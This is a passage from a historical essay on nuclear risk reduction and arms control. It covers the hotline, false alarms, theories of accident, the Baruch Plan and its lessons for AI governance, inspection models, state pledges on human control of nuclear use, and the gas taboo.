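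Communication between the capitals was slow. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and translate one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's main letters, and Khrushchev announced his final acceptance over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct "hotline", which opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, because leaders could read a written message carefully and were less likely to misunderstand it than a telephone call. During the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. In 1976, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, the two sides also agreed on "NUCFLASH" messages for urgent nuclear incidents.

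The hotline was set up within a year of the crisis, while the locks took decades, probably because the hotline cost little and did not reduce either military's readiness. But both arsenals kept growing, and the American one peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967. Armed bombers kept flying for more than five years afterward. A message between leaders also could not have helped the officers of B-59, who were out of contact with Moscow.

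### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missile attacks, had its most alarming failure on 9 November 1979. Its screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, and eight minutes later it concluded that an attack was under way, according to records that the National Security Archive has published. Kimball (2019) recounts that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency airborne command post took off.

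Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains why the operators took the false alarm seriously. The missiles seemed to be heading for command centres, bombers and missile silos, as they would in a real first strike, and the warning appeared at several command posts at once. But all the posts were receiving data from the same NORAD computer, which had mixed simulated missiles into its live data, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. UPI (2019) attributes the mistake to a launch drill, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Officers ended the alarm by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack.

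Another alarm followed on 3 June 1980. This time the number of missiles kept changing and the screens at different command posts did not match, so officers doubted the warning early on. Three days later the computers produced almost the same false data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but the airborne command post did not move. Engineers found a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

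Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", the National Security Archive reports. In a memo that Time magazine described, he also assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. The record of 1980 supports that assurance, but in November 1979 the data had at first looked unambiguous.

The best-known story from these alarms may be partly wrong. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that an aide woke him one night to report an attack, then told him it was a false alarm when he was about to call the president. Some accounts date this to November 1979 and others to June 1980. Notes by the aide, General William Odom, cast doubt on Brzezinski's version, which may combine two separate alarms.

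On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar then showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that calling Petrov the man who saved the world, as people often do, overstates the danger, because Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from radar before launching anything. But US-Soviet relations were very tense that autumn, and it's hard to know how the leadership would have treated a report of a real attack.

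### Normal accidents and high reliability

Social scientists disagree about whether good management could have made these systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that extra safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex and encourage people to take more risks.

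Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, had meanwhile studied how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant did hazardous work with very few accidents. Their research became the basis of high-reliability theory. The theory attributes such safety records to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, junior staff with the authority to act on dangers they see, and steady learning from mistakes.

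The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear forces. He treated these forces as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because they had discipline, money and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, and no accidental war had occurred. But he found a long series of close calls, including the bear at Duluth, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

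One of his examples shows how a safeguard can create a new danger. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was on a patrol that watched the early-warning radar at Thule. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed into the radar station and a bomb had exploded, the United States would have lost both the radar and the aircraft, as it would in a Soviet attack.

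Sagan also found that the organisations learned poorly. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two. In 1979, simulated data again entered the live warning system. Sagan blamed secrecy, fear of punishment and a habit of treating each close call as proof that the safeguards worked. NORAD then built a separate site for testing, but the 1980 alarms had a different cause.

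La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that accidents were impossible, only that some organisations avoided them remarkably well, and that Sagan had presented two compatible lines of research as rivals. Critics also complain that Perrow's theory is difficult to refute, because disasters and near misses both count as evidence for it, while a long safe period is taken to mean only that the accident has not happened yet.

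The dispute depends largely on whether design or luck kept each event from becoming a disaster. NORAD's procedures called for officers to compare warnings with other evidence, and in 1979 and 1980 this exposed the false alarms within minutes, as high-reliability theory predicts. At Goldsboro, one switch held after others had failed. On B-59, if Orlov was right, much depended on which officers were aboard. Perrow and Sagan seem right that unforeseen failures will keep happening, but the false alarms suggest that independent evidence and a few minutes to examine it can keep a failure from starting a war.

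### Human control in 2026

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the nuclear-armed states' written statements on human control. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Where it made the statement | What it promised or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
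| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment, with oversight by the highest leaders |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
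| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution on military AI | Support for human control of decisions on nuclear use |

These are mostly declarations of national policy, and their scope varies. The American and French wording includes the information that reaches a leader, while India's covers only the decision. The US Congress wrote a version into law for fiscal year 2025, stating that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds little clarity about national positions or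 key terms.

A person was in the loop in every false alarm from 1979 to 1983. Separate evidence and time to consult it helped those people, and a promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees neither. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI could shorten the time for judgment and that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own. If an AI system merged satellite and radar data into one assessment, an officer might also have no independent source to check, much like the command posts that all relied on one NORAD computer. Kimball proposes regular reports by the militaries, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" against AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

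The nuclear-armed states have resisted outside rules. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. In committee, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to United Nations records. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. None of the other nuclear-armed states supported it either (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

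China and the United States have gone a little further in their agreements with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

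Bessent described the agreement to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen. As he described it, the agreement covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but is less specific about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away (WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

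## Agreements between rivals: from the Baruch Plan to inspected arms limits

Coded locks and hotlines made existing nuclear weapons less likely to go off by mistake, but did not limit how many a country built. Rival states had to agree on limits, and they first tried within a year of Hiroshima. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr and a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago had already warned of an arms race. In December 1945 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, accepted the idea of a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States had to decide what to propose to it.

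### The plans of 1946

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the writing. They toured the bomb plants and finished in under eight weeks. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had expected only to list the options but ended up agreeing completely on the essentials of a plan.

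The document soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two chairmen. In it, the consultants rejected as unrealistic a simple promise not to use atomic weapons, and they did not think that inspecting national programmes would make such a promise safe. The same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so a country with its own nuclear industry would already have done much of the work of making weapons, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The consultants also thought that an agency that only policed other people's work would lack the technical skill to recognise a new danger.

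They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that made bomb material, and carry out research, including on explosives. Countries could keep their own laboratories and power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. (This isn't possible, though scientists at the time believed it was.) Any mine or enrichment plant that the Authority didn't control would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

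The United States would give up its lead in stages, releasing general scientific knowledge first and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb program by up to a year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made several changes to the plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe trace in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). He left most mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

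The order of the steps mattered more than the veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan required it to reveal its progress and deposits at the start, after which the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. His critics, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight regardless of the voting rules.

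Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet answer on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He reversed Baruch's order by proposing that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with atomic weapons, would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

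In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the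 Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it.

Better diplomacy could not easily have solved the problem underlying these attitudes. Only the Americans had the bomb, so any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed along the way. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme, at a time when some American generals openly favoured doing so.

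Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, two sides of equal strength, or leaders who feared an arms race far more than the actual leaders did. How much leaders fear an arms race depends partly on foresight, but the two governments also had incompatible aims in Europe, which a better forecast would not have changed.

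The two authors wrote their study to draw lessons for artificial intelligence, and they are careful about how far the comparison goes. The episode is a single case, and one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they put more weight on how people reasoned and bargained than on the fact that they failed. They also list ways in which AI differs:

- Private companies develop most AI, while governments owned the early nuclear programmes.
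- AI research is more public and international, and the technology already has great economic value in many countries.
- The dangers of AI are harder to see, and accidents may be harder to prevent.
- Nuclear tests and missile deployments are comparatively easy to observe, and governments can control the supply of nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry.
- Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

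Most of these differences would make AI harder to control, but a few in the historical setting could make it easier. Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less incompatible interests than those of 1946. They made that judgment before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Smaller agreements and how states checked them

Later negotiators gave up the idea of international ownership. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the Authority proposed in 1946. It oversees nuclear materials but does not own them. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was fairly common, so controlling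 all the mines was no longer practical anyway.

From 1963 the nuclear powers began to agree on narrower limits. The table gives the main ones.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own air sampling, seismometers and satellites | In force |
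| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
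| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The test ban covered only tests that outsiders could detect. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A small underground explosion is harder to identify, because on a seismometer of the early 1960s it could look like an earthquake. To tell the two apart, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets offered no more than three. They could not agree on a number, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

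For atmospheric nuclear testing, the four dates used to compare technologies are 1945, 1954, 1963 and the mid-1960s. The warning came in 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test ban treaty followed in 1963, and by the mid-1960s the radioactive carbon that the tests had left in the air was declining. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested above ground since the treaty, although France, which never joined, continued until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did much less to limit weapons, since the United States alone carried out roughly 700 more tests underground.

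Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had tested one before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament. The states without weapons also had to accept IAEA "safeguards", which work like a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, compare them with the records, put seals on containers and install cameras, so they notice if material goes missing. The agency aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, soon enough for other states to respond.

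Inspectors cannot find a secret factory by auditing declared material. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections, yet before the Gulf War of 1991 it ran a large weapons programme beside the sites inspectors visited. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples in places a government has not declared, but states choose whether to accept it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so it does not bind them. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

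In SALT I, the agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles. A similar American proposal had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to satellites, which had improved enough by 1972 for each side to count the other's missile silos without sending anyone to look. The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

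But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, and both sides then put several warheads on each missile. The world's stock of nuclear weapons rose from roughly 40,000 in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986.

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as the SALT I agreement, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and after 1974 to one. Negotiators wanted to limit defences because a country facing a strong defence tends to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Missile defence needs very large radars that take years to build, and in 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

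The two sides could sign for different reasons. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron doubts that the search for a stable balance explains Cold War arms control, which he sees partly as a way for two dominant powers to contain challenges to their position. His account fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places its strictest duties on states without nuclear weapons.

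### Why inspected agreements are rare

Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors would learn more than whether a country is complying. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country that means to keep its word could let in enough inspectors to prove it.

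Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. Let d be the chance that the watching state detects a secret build-up in a given period, say a year. Two limits apply:

- d must be at least d_min, the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile.
- d must be no more than d_max, the level at which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use the information.

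If satellites and spies already provide d_min, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and an agreement is possible only if d_min ≤ d_max.

The lower limit comes from the cheat's calculation. Suppose a secret build-up costs k and has a chance p of succeeding within the period. Success brings a gain G, measured against what the cheat would get if the agreement broke down. The cheat stands to lose S, the benefit it receives from the agreement, in either of two ways: the build-up succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or it fails and the other side detects it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay if

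pG − k ≤ [p + (1 − p)d] × S.

For example, if G = 20, S = 5 and k = 0.5, the watching state needs about a 22% chance of detection when p is 10% and about 63% when p is 20%. A country that could build a bomb quickly therefore needs much closer watching than one that could not, even if it is no more hostile.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was arming, there would be no upper limit on inspection, and the two states could always find a level that made an agreement worthwhile, however strong the temptation to cheat. An inspector trusted to report only "yes" or "no" would have the same effect. This is one reason people are interested in using AI systems as inspectors. States have generally doubted that a third party could keep secret whatever else it learned.

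The INF Treaty is a success that fits the model. The missiles it covered travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites could not follow them reliably, and reaching d_min required inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which put d above d_max for both sides. The Soviet Union refused the proposal, and American officials later realised that they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors could have used it to study stealth aircraft and other secret work.

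In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators looked for inspections that would reveal less. Inspectors could visit listed sites, and the Americans could keep a permanent post at the gate of one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the risk of detection high enough. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

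Inspected arms limits failed in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 and still had the scientists to try again, so the temptation to do so was strong. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier programme, and inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's work on biological weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. The United States would be satisfied only with access to almost everything, including the presidential palaces.

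Saddam had good reason to refuse. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself, so inspectors who questioned its staff about the weapons might also learn how he was protected. Here d_min was higher than d_max. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

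Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern before the nuclear age. In the 1920s and early 1930s the naval powers limited their largest warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit armies or air forces, because a factory for passenger planes could soon turn out bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked what it was making. Britain opposed inspection partly because it might have revealed how small the country's military stocks were. The head of the navy worried about showing "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany.

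The theory is harder to test than these cases suggest. Nobody can measure d_min or d_max directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials wrote and said. In the INF case, the Soviet limit rose partly because political leaders decided that their own military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. They decided this after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and it's hard to say how much cleverer inspections contributed to the agreement and how much Gorbachev's desire for one did. The theory seems best at explaining which weapons states choose to limit. It explains well why warships, silos and large radars came under agreements before warheads did.

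Detection also matters only if it has consequences. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act against violators because it wants to keep negotiations going. In the model, this would make cheating worthwhile even when d is high. The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this argument. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but Russia denied it and did not change its behaviour during the five years of complaints before the United States withdrew. The Krasnoyarsk radar is evidence against the argument, though the Soviet government gave way only when it wanted better relations for other reasons.

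### Fewer nuclear states and fewer warheads

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970, and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

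Kennedy's figures described what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating, so the lower number does not show that he forecast badly. It also does not show how much the treaty achieved, because countries also had other reasons not to build a bomb. Many that could have built one had an American promise of protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop when they began to try. Others decided that a bomb was not worth building. The treaty probably helped most by letting neighbours see that neither was building a weapon, which removed a common reason for starting. It did not stop the states that wanted a bomb badly enough to stay outside the treaty or leave it.

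The number of warheads worldwide has also fallen, according to independent estimates, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of them. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the reductions to a series of agreements between the two countries. The timing partly supports this. Stocks grew under SALT I, which limited launchers, and fell after the INF Treaty and the 1991 START I treaty, which cut the forces themselves and brought in inspectors.

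But the Cold War was ending at the same time, which would have led to cuts anyway. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or any inspections. They relied on reciprocity, in which each side keeps up its restraint because the other could respond in kind. Treaties were more useful for making the cuts in long-range weapons visible and harder to reverse while the treaties were in force.

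### What has lapsed

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences against smaller states, and left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START was then the only agreement still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty took effect in February 2011, and both countries announced that they had met its limits by February 2018.

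Inspections ended before the treaty's limits did. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, but said it would keep to the limits. After that the Americans were less sure that it was complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. Inspectors could have looked under a missile's nose cone and counted the warheads.

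In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Since then, the two largest nuclear powers have had no legally binding limits on their long-range forces. Apart from short breaks between treaties, such limits had been in place since the early 1970s.

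The American government objected that the treaty left out China. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced several. China has long refused to join talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it has been building weapons quickly. To agree on a limit, the three governments would have to settle whether China should be allowed to catch up, which they could not do through inspections.

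Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. It also reports a small change in China's position, as Xi did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him to do.

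Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the three leaders gave no date for the dialogue, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying nuclear arms control talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Ryabkov assesses the possibility of resuming dialogue on nuclear weapons* (2026).

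In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites could check the size of the forces fairly well, since silos, submarines and bombers are easy to count. They could not check whether warheads had been added, because a missile with one warhead looks much the same from above as one with several.

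## Bans and norms against use: gas, bombing and germ weapons

Most of the nuclear agreements limited how many weapons a state could have or where it could test them. Governments have also tried to forbid certain weapons and ways of fighting altogether. In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, 26 states made early attempts to restrict poison gas and bombing from the air. Later agreements also covered germ weapons.

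### Poison gas

At The Hague, the main European powers promised each other not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gases, though no army had such a shell yet. The United States did not join. Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, opposed the promise because he saw no reason to spare soldiers from gas when navies were free to drown hundreds of sailors.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French trenches. Germany's defenders argued that the Hague declaration covered only projectiles, not cylinders. Britain released its own chlorine five months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Gas injured about a million soldiers during the war and killed roughly 90,000, about 1% of the military dead.

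The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use in war of all poisonous gases, however an army delivered them. It also banned the use of bacteria. But states could still make and store gas, and many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined on condition that they could use it against any state that used it first or had not joined. Japan did not ratify the Protocol until 1970, and the United States did not until 1975.

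All the major powers had gas in the Second World War, but apart from a few small or disputed incidents, the European armies did not use it against each other. Opponents who could not retaliate with gas were less safe. Italian aircraft had sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and villages in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre notes that during the war Japan used gas in China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and against its own Kurdish population.

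The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators later found that its forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine, which has too many industrial uses to be abolished.

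Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy living in England was poisoned with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies involvement in either. Inspectors looking for an army's stockpile are unlikely to find the few grams of poison an assassin needs.

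### Why gas stayed off the battlefield

The simplest explanation for the restraint of 1939 to 1945 is fear of retaliation. Hermann Ochsner, a German general who had led chemical troops, considered it Hitler's main reason for avoiding large-scale gas warfare, according to Allison, Herzog and Sukin's *Too brutal for war* (2026). German chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than anything the Allies had, but wrongly assumed the Allies had discovered it too. The Allies kept gas close to the front in case they needed to retaliate. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, and more than 80 servicemen died of gas poisoning.

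Fear of retaliation explains less about why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan had little means of responding in kind. American planners proposed using gas on Iwo Jima, where nearly 7,000 Americans later died, but President Roosevelt reportedly refused. After Roosevelt died in April, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japanese holdouts.

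The political scientist Richard Price raised another difficulty in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Both sides in Europe could also retaliate for air raids on cities, yet they carried them out. Price argued that governments treated gas differently because of a taboo. In 1899 diplomats had set gas apart as a dishonourable weapon before any army had it. Their rule collapsed in the First World War, but the idea that gas needed its own rule survived. Roosevelt used the language of a taboo in June 1943, when he said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas. But in July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against the attacks on practical grounds.

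Before World War II, states had agreed to limit gas, the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but only the limit on gas lasted. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Jeffrey Legro argued that a limit held when the weapon did not fit the way a military service liked to fight. Gas depended on the wind, forced an army's own men into masks and slowed its advance. The German army also relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect. But British bomber commanders had built their force to attack an enemy's homeland, and they pressed for permission to do it. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro describes wartime decisions as a hard test for his theory, because most scholars expect governments at war to respond to the enemy rather than to their own military's customs.

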